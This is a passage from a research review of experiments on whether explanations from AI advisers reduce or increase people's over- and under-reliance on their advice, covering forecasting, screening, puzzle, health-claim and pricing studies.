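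Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran what they believe was the first controlled test. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether each of 12 houses in the American city of Ames had sold for a low, medium or high price. A simple statistical model was right about six of them. For each feature of a house, such as its age, the system calculated how strongly that feature supported a given price band:

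weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature in this price band / probability of the feature in the other bands)

If old houses are four times as common among low-priced homes as among the rest, a house's old age counts in favour of "low". If they are equally common in both groups, the weight is zero. If they are less common among low-priced homes, the weight is negative and old age counts against "low".

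| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for that price band | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for all three bands, no recommendation | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points, but it reduced agreement with right answers even more. Showing the evidence for all three bands restored most of the lost agreement with right answers without raising agreement with wrong ones. People shown this evidence and people shown a recommendation both took about 18 minutes, so the extra effort Miller expected did not show up in the time they spent.

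This is the best result for Miller's proposal, but it depends on the evidence being sound. For one expensive house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who had to choose from the evidence got it wrong. The study also had no unaided group, so Le and colleagues can't say how much of the discrimination came from the evidence. Participants without a recommendation may have agreed with the model partly because they had reached the same answer on their own.

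A newer test by Benk and Miller (2026), reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, was less favourable. In it, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some explored the evidence without a recommendation, and others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), with or without further help. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

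People given a recommendation did need less evidence than people working alone before they said that a theme was present, and those also given an explanation needed the least. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those working alone.

Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias and argue that a good overseer should keep an independent one. But people working alone were already very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a recommendation moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Requiring less evidence could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people, but it could also help a doctor deciding whether to order scans miss fewer tumours.

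### When the user can't check

The main objection to the cost-benefit account is that in many tasks the user can't check the answer with reasonable effort. People often ask AI for advice because they lack the knowledge or time to work out the answer. A child-welfare worker can confirm that a risk model has the right family history, but not whether a child will come to harm in the next two years. The shop manager can see that a forecast leaves out the rival, but can't learn from any explanation whether the autumn will be wet.

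Better design can sometimes make checking easier, as the coloured line did in the mazes. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Helena Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand. "Maybe we need to build some," she says. But when an AI predicts the future, the information that would reveal a mistake may not exist yet when the person has to decide.

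The objection limits where explanations can help, but it doesn't refute the account, which predicts that they will fail in such cases. If a check has almost no chance of revealing a mistake, q is close to zero, and people have no reason to check, however short or detailed the explanation is. They will rely on their general trust in the system, which a fluent explanation may raise. This could be why explanations did not make people more accurate at predicting incomes from census data, a task in which they had no way to look up what anyone earned.

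The length of an explanation should therefore matter less than how easily it lets the reader find mistakes. Readers can benefit from a long proof if they can test each line, but a short reason can be useless if it would sound just as good for a wrong answer. Explanations should help most when the task is hard, the stakes are high and a mistake is easy to see once the reader knows where to look.

The account also predicts that people will check less as AI systems improve. If the manager comes to believe the forecast is badly wrong one time in a hundred, instead of one in ten, a check is worth £4 instead of £40. An explanation that takes £10 worth of time to check used to be worth reading, but now the manager will skip it and accept the rare bad forecast.

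## Whether leaving out the explanation causes misuse

The four views predict different effects of leaving out the explanation. If people misuse advice because they can't see the grounds for it, they should reject more right advice and accept more wrong advice in the AI-only condition than when the same advice comes with an explanation. The view that there is a right amount of explanation predicts the same, provided the comparison is with a moderate explanation. If explanations mainly persuade, people who don't get one should reject more right advice but accept less wrong advice. If explanations help only when they make checking easier, leaving out an explanation that doesn't do this should make little difference.

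To show that leaving out the explanation causes misuse, a study has to compare people's error rates with and without one, because people also go wrong with explained advice.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between answers that were either right or wrong. The comparison between AI-only advice and explained advice covers 7,706 participants and measures the effect of explanations as

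effect size = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary, so the effect size makes results from easy and hard tasks comparable.

| Studies included | Effect of adding explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
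| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. If scores follow a normal curve, a random person who saw explanations would outscore a random person who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations did nothing. Explained advice had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help, which corresponds to about 64%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

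Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias reported significantly larger gains (p = 0.02 for the differences between risk levels). A study could get a worse rating if, for example, the researchers dropped more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis or didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. Without the four studies at high risk, the effect was no longer significant.

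The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). But for two of the three types, the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit or some harm. These are example-based explanations and counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. Haag looked for only these three types, so the results may not apply to the fluent paragraphs that language models write.

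Accuracy also combines the two kinds of misuse, as the invented user's results showed. If the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a 5-point fall in under-reliance exactly offsets a 20-point rise in over-reliance, so a meta-analysis of accuracy would find no effect.

The meta-analysis is still evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that leaving out explanations makes both errors much more common. If it did, adding explanations would reduce both, and the two improvements could not cancel out. A 10-point fall in each error rate would raise accuracy by 10 points, however good the AI was. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an effect size of 0.67, about four times the upper limit of Haag's interval for all studies. So the explanations researchers have typically tested do not, on average, prevent severe misuse of both kinds. They may still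 do so in particular settings, since five of the 68 comparisons accounted for most of the variation in results.

### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) counted the two kinds of error separately. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They recorded whether participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the AI's advice, or a right answer to a wrong one. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's verdict. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong on half the cars. They did not tell participants the correct answers during the experiment.

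The averages below are calculated from the correlations in the paper.

| Changes per person, over 12 cars | AI-only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From a wrong answer to a right one | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| From a right answer to a wrong one | 0.85 | 1.14 |

People who saw explanations made slightly more helpful and harmful changes to their answers, with a larger increase in harmful ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. They don't support the idea that leaving out the explanation caused over-reliance, since people who saw the AI's advice without an explanation gave up fewer of their own right answers.

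Matschak and colleagues also found that people who considered the AI more transparent tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both beliefs were associated with more harmful changes. After controlling for these beliefs, the researchers found that perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful changes, so they argue that explanations can help and harm at the same time. That is possible, but participants gave these ratings after the task. The explanations also had only a small effect on perceived transparency, so most of the differences in it had some other cause.

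### Adding the explanation later

Another way to isolate the explanation is to show it after the advice and see what changes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 students in *The Persuasion Paradox*, an earlier version of their paper on logic questions and visual puzzles. As the section on persuasion described, the students' accuracy on the puzzles rose when they saw the AI's answer but not when they then saw its explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 before any help and 3.61 after the AI's answer. It rose to 3.81 after the explanation (p = .010).

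A later analysis looked separately at right and wrong advice in 206 cases where the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students gave the right answer in 64.8% of cases after seeing the advice and 62.0% after seeing the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer in 33.7% of cases both times. On these puzzles, students made as many errors with the explanation as without it, or very slightly more, but felt surer of their answers.

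The explanation may have had less effect because it came late. The students had already given two answers by then, and some may not have wanted to change their minds again. An explanation shown with the advice could have more influence. The sample was also small, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the lack of a difference.

In a second experiment on puzzles, 100 students in five groups of 20 saw all their help at once. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, and those who also saw a written explanation were right 57.0% of the time. But the group with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. The answer-only group corrected more of them but was less accurate overall, so it must have followed less of the right advice. This pattern fits the persuasion view, although the revised version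 of the paper reports no significant differences between the types of help on this task.

### Screening ideas for a competition

Puzzles and car prices are artificial tests, but *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) studied a real selection process run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for social ventures. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a competition on health equity. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

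On subjective criteria, which relied on personal judgment, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and volunteers behaved in much the same way. The difference between criteria fits the idea that people use explanations to check advice when they can. A screener can check a factual objection against the entry itself, but can't do the same with the opinion that an idea lacks promise.

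Mouse movements gave some support to this interpretation. Screeners who spent more effort on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting an entry overrode the AI more often, especially if they were given a rationale. Screeners who engaged more with its objections on subjective criteria agreed with it more. But the screeners chose how closely to look, so those who looked more closely may have differed in other ways.

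The researchers have since changed one of their main conclusions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, found that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, and that the rationale added no further improvement. A newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* for the trade outlet iStart, found that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. Explained advice led to no better decisions than bare advice in either version, but it is less certain whether the rationale removed the benefit of the advice.

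The newer version measures quality against the judgment of four human experts. With a rationale, screeners became especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection. They rejected more entries that the experts would have kept, so in those cases the rationale increased over-reliance. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, screeners also let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected. The rationale therefore seems to have made screeners more willing to reject both good and bad entries.

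Okoone reports overall agreement with the AI of about 75% in both groups that saw its advice, compared with 54% among people who worked without it. Any extra compliance must therefore have been small, or limited to certain kinds of advice. Measuring agreement alone would have missed the increase in good ideas that people rejected.

How much that increase matters depends on what happens after the first screening. A later round of judging can catch a weak entry that gets through, but nobody is likely to look again at a good one that was rejected. The four experts could also misjudge ideas, particularly unusual ones. Their verdicts are a reasonable benchmark for screening, but they don't show which ventures would have succeeded.

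### Learning whether the advice was right

In many of these experiments, people never found out which advice was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that this made explanations look less useful than they are. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, they re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, comparing those that told people the correct answers with those that didn't.

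Their measure, synergy, is how much better a person and an AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone, in standard deviations. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%. The AI has helped the person, but synergy is negative because the AI would have done better alone.

| | No feedback on answers | Feedback on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
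| Advice with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair was estimated to do better than either alone, but the 95% interval includes zero. The estimated difference between these two conditions, 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94), is the strongest result in the analysis. In studies without explanations, the researchers found no evidence that feedback mattered.

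Feedback might help people learn how to use explanations. The shop manager can't tell from one forecast whether "strong autumn sales" is a good reason to order 1,000 umbrellas. After several autumns, the manager may notice that the software gives this reason whenever it overestimates demand. The explanation then becomes a useful cue, even if it was only persuasive before. Advice without an explanation gives the manager less to learn from, although they could still find out how often the software is right.

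The evidence for this is thin, because only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made synergy more likely. Only five papers combined feedback with explanations. One was the study of reviews and logic questions by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. A person and an AI are more likely to do better together than either would alone when their accuracy is similar than when the AI is much more accurate and the person mostly adds mistakes.

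Feedback isn't always enough, either. Marusich and colleagues gave people the correct answer after every prediction, and explanations still made little difference to accuracy. Perhaps 20 predictions were too few to learn from, or the explanations for right and wrong predictions were too similar to tell apart.

The table also can't show what happens when a designer removes an explanation from a particular system, because its rows come from different studies with different tasks and AI systems. The intervals for explained and unexplained advice overlap whether or not people got feedback. The re-analysis is a good reason to test feedback and explanations together, but it isn't yet enough evidence to expect the combination to work.

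### People who think they know better

The effect of leaving out an explanation may also depend on how much people think they know. In the staged puzzle experiment, students saw the AI's answer before any explanation. When the AI's answer differed from their own, students who were least sure of their first answer switched 81.8% of the time, while those who were most sure switched 35.9% of the time.

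In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) studied such differences with 529 online workers. Participants played the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which three people repeatedly eat out and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. On any one night, a diner always does better by ordering lobster, but everyone does worse if all three order it, and companions may copy a greedy choice the next time. Each participant played with two simulated companions and had to work out how they tended to respond.

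When players moved the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended a dish. It also showed some players a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish. The researchers gave different groups versions with no, some or many deliberate errors. They asked players beforehand how familiar they were with this kind of game, and tested how well they understood the rules.

People who claimed more familiarity tended to understand the game less well (a correlation of about −0.30). They also reported more trust in the Dining Guru but followed its advice less often. They may have thought its advice was good but their own judgment was better. They may also have given the trust ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

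Explanations had no general effect on how often people followed the advice. They raised the rate from about 30% to about 40% among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity, but made no significant difference among the other three quarters.

That increase probably helped players on average, or at least did no harm. The Dining Guru chose the best dish in 78% of rounds in its most accurate version and 60% in its least accurate, while players chose it in 59%. Leaving out the chart therefore seems to have caused some under-reliance among people who knew they were beginners. But Schaffer and colleagues did not report separately how often players followed right and wrong recommendations, so the chart may have helped beginners recognise good advice or just encouraged them to take more of it.

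The chart affected the quarter who claimed the most familiarity differently. They followed the advice about as often with the chart as without it, but understood their companions' behaviour less well when they had it. The researchers measured this understanding by stopping the second game and asking players to estimate how often each companion returned a favour or a slight. The researchers suspect that the chart overloaded these players. Or the players may have stopped keeping track because the chart seemed to do it for them.

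These results come from splitting the players into four groups after the main comparison had found no effect, so they need repeating. If further studies confirm them, leaving out explanations could harm some users even when the average across all users shows no effect. Asking people how expert they are would also be a poor way to decide who needs an explanation, because the players who claimed to know the most about the game tended to know less.

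### The verdict on unexplained advice

Leaving out the explanation does not generally cause severe misuse. People do misuse unexplained advice, but adding an explanation usually makes little difference to how often they are right. When an explanation does change their behaviour, it more often leads them to accept advice they would have rejected. This probably helped beginners at the Diner's Dilemma and the used-car buyers who judged asking prices, but it led the people screening competition entries to lose good ideas.

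In the first convoy experiment, however, people accepted far more of the agent's wrong suggestions when they didn't see its reasons. Students answering logic questions also caught more of ChatGPT-5's mistakes when they saw its explanations. In both cases, people could use the explanation to check the advice. Leaving out an explanation like that can cause serious over-reliance, though omitting one that would sound equally good for a wrong answer probably prevents some over-reliance.

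A better test would vary explanations and feedback in the same experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to get advice alone, advice with explanations, advice with feedback, or advice with both. A fifth group would answer without AI, to show what people already know. Everyone would answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the AI's advice would be right on three-quarters of them. People could check the explanation against material on the screen for only half of the questions.

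The experiment would have to be large for a single study. If individual error rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 800 people in each of the four groups with AI advice to have an 80% chance of detecting that feedback changes the effect of explanations by 5 points. That is still less than half the number of people in Haag's comparison.

If leaving out explanations causes misuse in general, people who see advice alone should accept wrong answers and reject right ones clearly more often than people who also see explanations, both on questions where the explanation can be checked and on questions where it can't. If explanations only persuade, people who see advice alone should reject more right answers but accept fewer wrong ones. If explanations help by letting people check the advice, they should reduce over-reliance only on questions where people can check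 the explanation. If people need feedback to learn how far to trust an explanation, the benefit should grow as they answer more questions, but only in the group that gets both explanations and feedback.

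## Whether simple explanations lead people to reject advice or to accept it blindly

One prediction is that simple explanations lead people to reject advice, and the opposite prediction is that they lead people to accept it blindly. Suppose the only explanation beside the software's forecast is that 1,000 is the average of the last ten autumns. The shop manager may be disappointed that the software does nothing cleverer and order the 800 umbrellas they first had in mind, which is under-reliance if the forecast is good. Or they may be content to have a reason and order 1,000 without further thought, which is over-reliance if the forecast is bad. The claim about "severe misuse" is compatible with both predictions.

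### The same forecasts from an average and a neural network

Haubitz and colleagues predicted that a plain average would probably disappoint people, because most respondents in an earlier survey had described an algorithm as a set of equations or a step-by-step procedure. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers gave all 509 participants the same advice. They told 171 nothing about its source, 171 that it was an average of past demand, and 167 that it came from a neural network.

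| What participants learned | Weight on advice | Mean error | Advice ignored | Advice adopted in full | Understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 111.2 | 23% | 19% | 3.65 |
| The forecast is an average | 36.5% | 135.0 | 42% | 17% | 6.36 |
| The forecast comes from a neural network | 55.6% | 106.8 | 20% | 28% | 4.64 |

The error is the average distance, in units, between a participant's final forecasts and the products' true mean demand. The algorithm's error was 66.2, so every group would have done much better by copying its forecasts.

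Learning that the forecast was an average reduced the weight people gave the advice by almost 13 percentage points (p < .001) and raised their error by 21%. Learning about the network increased the weight by about 6 points (p = .019). Error also fell slightly, but that could be due to chance. If the shop manager started at 800 umbrellas and gave the forecast of 1,000 these weights, they would order 899 with no explanation, 873 after learning about the average and 911 after learning about the network.

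People who learned about the average used the algorithm least, although they said they understood it best. Most of the drop in use came from people who dismissed the advice altogether. The share of forecasts that participants adopted in full barely changed, so there is little sign that the simple explanation also led some people to copy the advice.

But the experiment may have left out the people most likely to accept advice blindly. The researchers admitted only workers who passed a comprehension test on the first attempt, and more than half of those who took it failed.

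### The plateau

After their final forecasts, participants who knew the method rated whether its complexity suited the task. A rating of 1 meant much too simple, 4 appropriate and 7 much too complex. The average scored 3.02 and the network 4.55. The researchers then fitted two straight lines to the ratings and the weights on advice, and the lines met at 4:

- Below 4, the weight fell by 0.151 for each point the rating dropped (p < .001).
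- Above 4, it rose by 0.014 for each point the rating increased (p = .395).

Someone who rated the method at 2 therefore put about 30 percentage points less weight on the advice than someone who rated it at 4. Above 4, the line is almost flat. Judging by the p-value, the true slope there is probably between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 5 for each rating point, so a steep drop is unlikely. Haubitz and colleagues call this shape a plateau curve in the published version of the paper, from 2022.

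At the plateau, people who thought the method appropriate gave the advice slightly more weight than people who knew nothing about the method, but the difference was not significant. Explaining the algorithm could therefore reduce people's use of the advice much more than it could increase it.

Because the ratings came last, some participants may have ignored the advice for other reasons and then called the method too simple to justify it. Answers to another question suggest that this doesn't fully explain the result. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they thought the recommendations "will be valuable"; judging by the wording, they answered this before using the recommendations. The mean rating was 5.57 with no explanation, 5.47 for the network and only 4.90 for the average. This lower expectation accounted for about 0.05 of the 0.13 drop in weight on advice.

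### Spare parts in the classroom

The forecasting experiment grew out of a tool the Cologne researchers had built to help an equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The company chose to explain the algorithm to its planners because it expected the explanation to make them follow the tool's recommendations more closely.

In October 2019, the researchers tested that expectation on 541 students in an operations management class. In each of 15 rounds, students chose which bicycle parts to take to a repair job without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm divided each part's chance of being needed by its weight, then packed the parts with the highest ratios until it reached the limit. This method gave the best possible selection for these problems.

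Students who saw only the algorithm's selection adopted it 76.9% of the time. Those who also received a detailed briefing on the method adopted it 7.6 percentage points less often, and rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable. Yet in a survey of 450 students in the same class, about 95% said they would want to know how such an algorithm worked.

The same group, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, found a similar effect in a forecasting task (*Keep It Mystic?*, 2020). Explaining a simple but optimal algorithm helped people understand it, but they used its advice less and their forecasts were less accurate.

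### When an average is obviously enough

The published paper adds another forecasting experiment, from September 2021, with more than 500 participants. This time, the researchers told everyone at the start that demand for each product fluctuated randomly around a constant level. An average is a sensible forecast for such a product. The more complex method was a regression that first checked for a trend, a step that added nothing useful here.

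The drop disappeared, and all three groups gave the advice similar weight. Mean error did not differ significantly between people given no explanation (118.1) and people who learned about the average (121.1). People who still thought the method too simple used its advice less, so the plateau curve appeared again.

People therefore seem to reject a simple method mainly when they can't tell that it suits the task. In the original experiment, participants saw ten past values on a chart and had some reason to worry that an average would miss a trend. A participant in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018) had a similar doubt about an algorithm that judged the mood of people's writing. After seeing how it rated individual words, the participant wondered whether it was "just as simple as positive versus negative words".

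Other studies of prediction tasks have not found that explaining a method makes people use it less. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. Some saw six charts showing how features such as temperature and time of day affected a model's predictions. Among participants who had to decide in advance whether to use the model, those who saw the charts chose it slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone also learned that the model was wrong by about 80 bikes on average. This may have kept people from being disappointed in the model, because it gave them a better basis for judging it than how sophisticated it looked.

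*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) found that people changed forecasts less when the system was transparent. The forecasts came from Prophet, a more elaborate method than an average, so this result also fits the plateau curve.

### What the Cologne experiments leave open

The advice in these experiments was always good, so they can't refute the prediction that simple explanations lead people to accept wrong advice.

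These results are also weak evidence about explanations that are too short, because Haubitz and colleagues varied how simple the algorithm seemed. The students in the classroom study received a detailed briefing on a simple method and followed its advice less. A shorter briefing would have revealed the same simple method, and giving no briefing worked better. A single sentence mentioning a neural network might have raised the use of advice as much as the full description did, but the researchers didn't test one.

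### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation with no content is a sharper test of blind acceptance. If people accept advice because they see something that looks like a reason, they should accept it about as often with an empty explanation as with a real one.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. For a small request, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

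*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real ones, which described how the app used the details and how certain its recommendations were.

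| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations made people feel they understood when they had no grounds to. The evidence that the explanations changed people's choices is weaker. Four of the ten people given the empty explanation for the meals chose the salad, compared with none of the ten in the comparison group, and that difference could be due to chance (p = .09). The explanation also promised that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise rather than to the meaningless reason attached to it.

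Choosing the salad was not an error either, because the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would affect her results too much. The study therefore measured compliance rather than over-reliance. Eiband and colleagues suggest giving a comparison group empty explanations, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having an explanation at all.

Poor explanations can also make people trust or follow an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that had little to do with how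 it made its predictions than when it gave no explanations.

### Short reasons from language models

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) compared good and bad short explanations on a larger scale. Its 300 participants rated ten health statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They then saw a simulated AI's verdict, which was wrong for half the statements, and rated each statement again. Some saw only the verdict. Others also saw a short explanation that was vague or irrelevant, or even supported the opposite verdict. The rest saw the verdict with a plausible explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

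The averages below come from the paper's results for each statement. The five statements with wrong verdicts appear to be the first five on the paper's list.

| Explanation | Moved towards wrong advice | Moved towards right advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| Vague or implausible | 58.5% | 60.7% |
| Plausible | 71.9% | 65.7% |

Advice with a bad explanation swayed people about as often as advice with no explanation, although 42% of those who saw bad explanations complained about the quality of the advice. This counts against both the prediction that people would reject the advice and the prediction that they would accept it more readily, at least for health claims that they had no strong views on.

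Plausible explanations increased acceptance, and more so when the advice was wrong. Before seeing any advice, most participants were right about three of the five statements on which the advice was wrong. Wrong advice with a plausible explanation made the majority wrong about all three, compared with one when the explanation was bad and none when there was no explanation. But participants had little incentive to be accurate, and a small shift on a 21-point scale counted as moving towards the advice.

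*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the short summaries of a model's reasoning that many chatbots display. High-school graduates judged whether answers to eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and half were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgment.

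The table covers three of the five groups, each of about 25 people. The rates follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52.1% | 12.5 points |
| Answer and an argument that it is correct | 75.0% | 58.3% | 16.7 points |

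The summary barely changed how often people accepted answers, so this experiment gives no evidence that a condensed explanation makes people stop checking. An argument written to defend the answer had a larger effect. Palod and colleagues describe such arguments as persuasive but not informative, although in their data acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. The groups were so small that differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

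*AI Knows Best?* also found that the simpler kind of explanation was less risky. Written reasons made tutors and online workers significantly more likely to accept wrong suggestions (p = .004), but highlighting the relevant text did not significantly increase this likelihood (p = .48).

A partial explanation may make people think harder, because it helps them start checking the advice but leaves them to finish. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared no, partial and full explanations in experiments where 474 people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected errors in a text. It concludes that partial explanations can be valuable where reducing over-reliance is critical.

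### When each prediction holds

The evidence that simple explanations disappoint people is strongest when the explanation reveals a method that seems too crude and people have their own estimate to use instead. Telling them why the method suits the task may prevent this disappointment, as in the follow-up forecasting experiment. Stating the method's accuracy might also help.

Blind acceptance seems to depend more on how plausible an explanation is than on how simple it is. People accepted more wrong health advice when it came with a convincing reason that they couldn't easily check. Short explanations that people can check may have the opposite effect. When the map showed only one route, people who saw the convoy agent's brief reasons accepted far fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who didn't.

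To separate these reactions, an experiment would have to vary the method, the length of the explanation and the quality of the advice independently. Participants could forecast demand for products using advice based on past sales. They would be told that the advice is either an average or the output of a neural network, in a description either a sentence or a page long. Two more groups would see no explanation or one that contains no information. For half the products, participants would also read about a recent change, such as a new competitor, that the advice doesn't take into account.

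| Reaction | Weight on good forecasts | Weight on forecasts that miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| A simple method disappoints people | Lower for the average, whether the description is short or long | Lower by about the same amount |
| Any short reason satisfies people | Higher for short explanations, including the empty one | Higher by about the same amount |
| People use the explanation to check the advice | About the same | Lower when the explanation shows that the forecast uses only past sales |

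The researchers should ask participants whether the method seems too simple before showing them the forecasts, so that nobody can use the rating to justify a decision they have already made. They should also report how many people ignored the advice and how many adopted it in full. If a short explanation disappoints some people and satisfies others, the average weight on advice could stay the same while both kinds of misuse become more common.

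## Whether complex explanations overload people or impress them

A complex explanation could increase over-reliance by overloading people, so that they can't find the mistake among the details, or by impressing them, so that they take the detail as a sign of competence and don't look for a mistake. Suppose the shop manager gets a forty-page printout with the forecast of 1,000 umbrellas. An overloaded manager searches the pages for any mention of the new rival, gets lost and gives up, while an impressed manager assumes the forecast accounts for everything and places the order.

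In the cost-benefit account, checking is harder for an overloaded manager and less likely to reveal the mistake, so the manager needs less detail or a note about where to look. A manager who is impressed by the explanation thinks a mistake is unlikely and needs a reason to doubt the forecast, such as the software's record of past errors.

Experiments can partly distinguish people who are impressed by a complex explanation from people who are overloaded by it. Impressed people should feel more confident in the advice and follow more of it, whether it is right or wrong. Overloaded people should miss mistakes they would otherwise have noticed, without necessarily becoming more confident, and they should do better when someone points them to the problem.

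### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The best-known evidence for overload comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021), the study of non-experts behind MIT Technology Review's warning about too much transparency. It reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model, which added a fixed amount for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the model's prediction. In the first three experiments, the model had either two or eight features, but the two versions' predictions were almost always the same.

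Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The flaw was visible to people who could see the model's calculation, since the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. Yet in most of the experiments, these people corrected the price less than those who couldn't see the calculation.

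| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Effect of showing the workings on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People guessed the model's prediction, saw it, then gave their own | Smaller corrections (p = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices typical of the whole US | Smaller corrections (p < .001) |
| 3 | 999 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = .847) |
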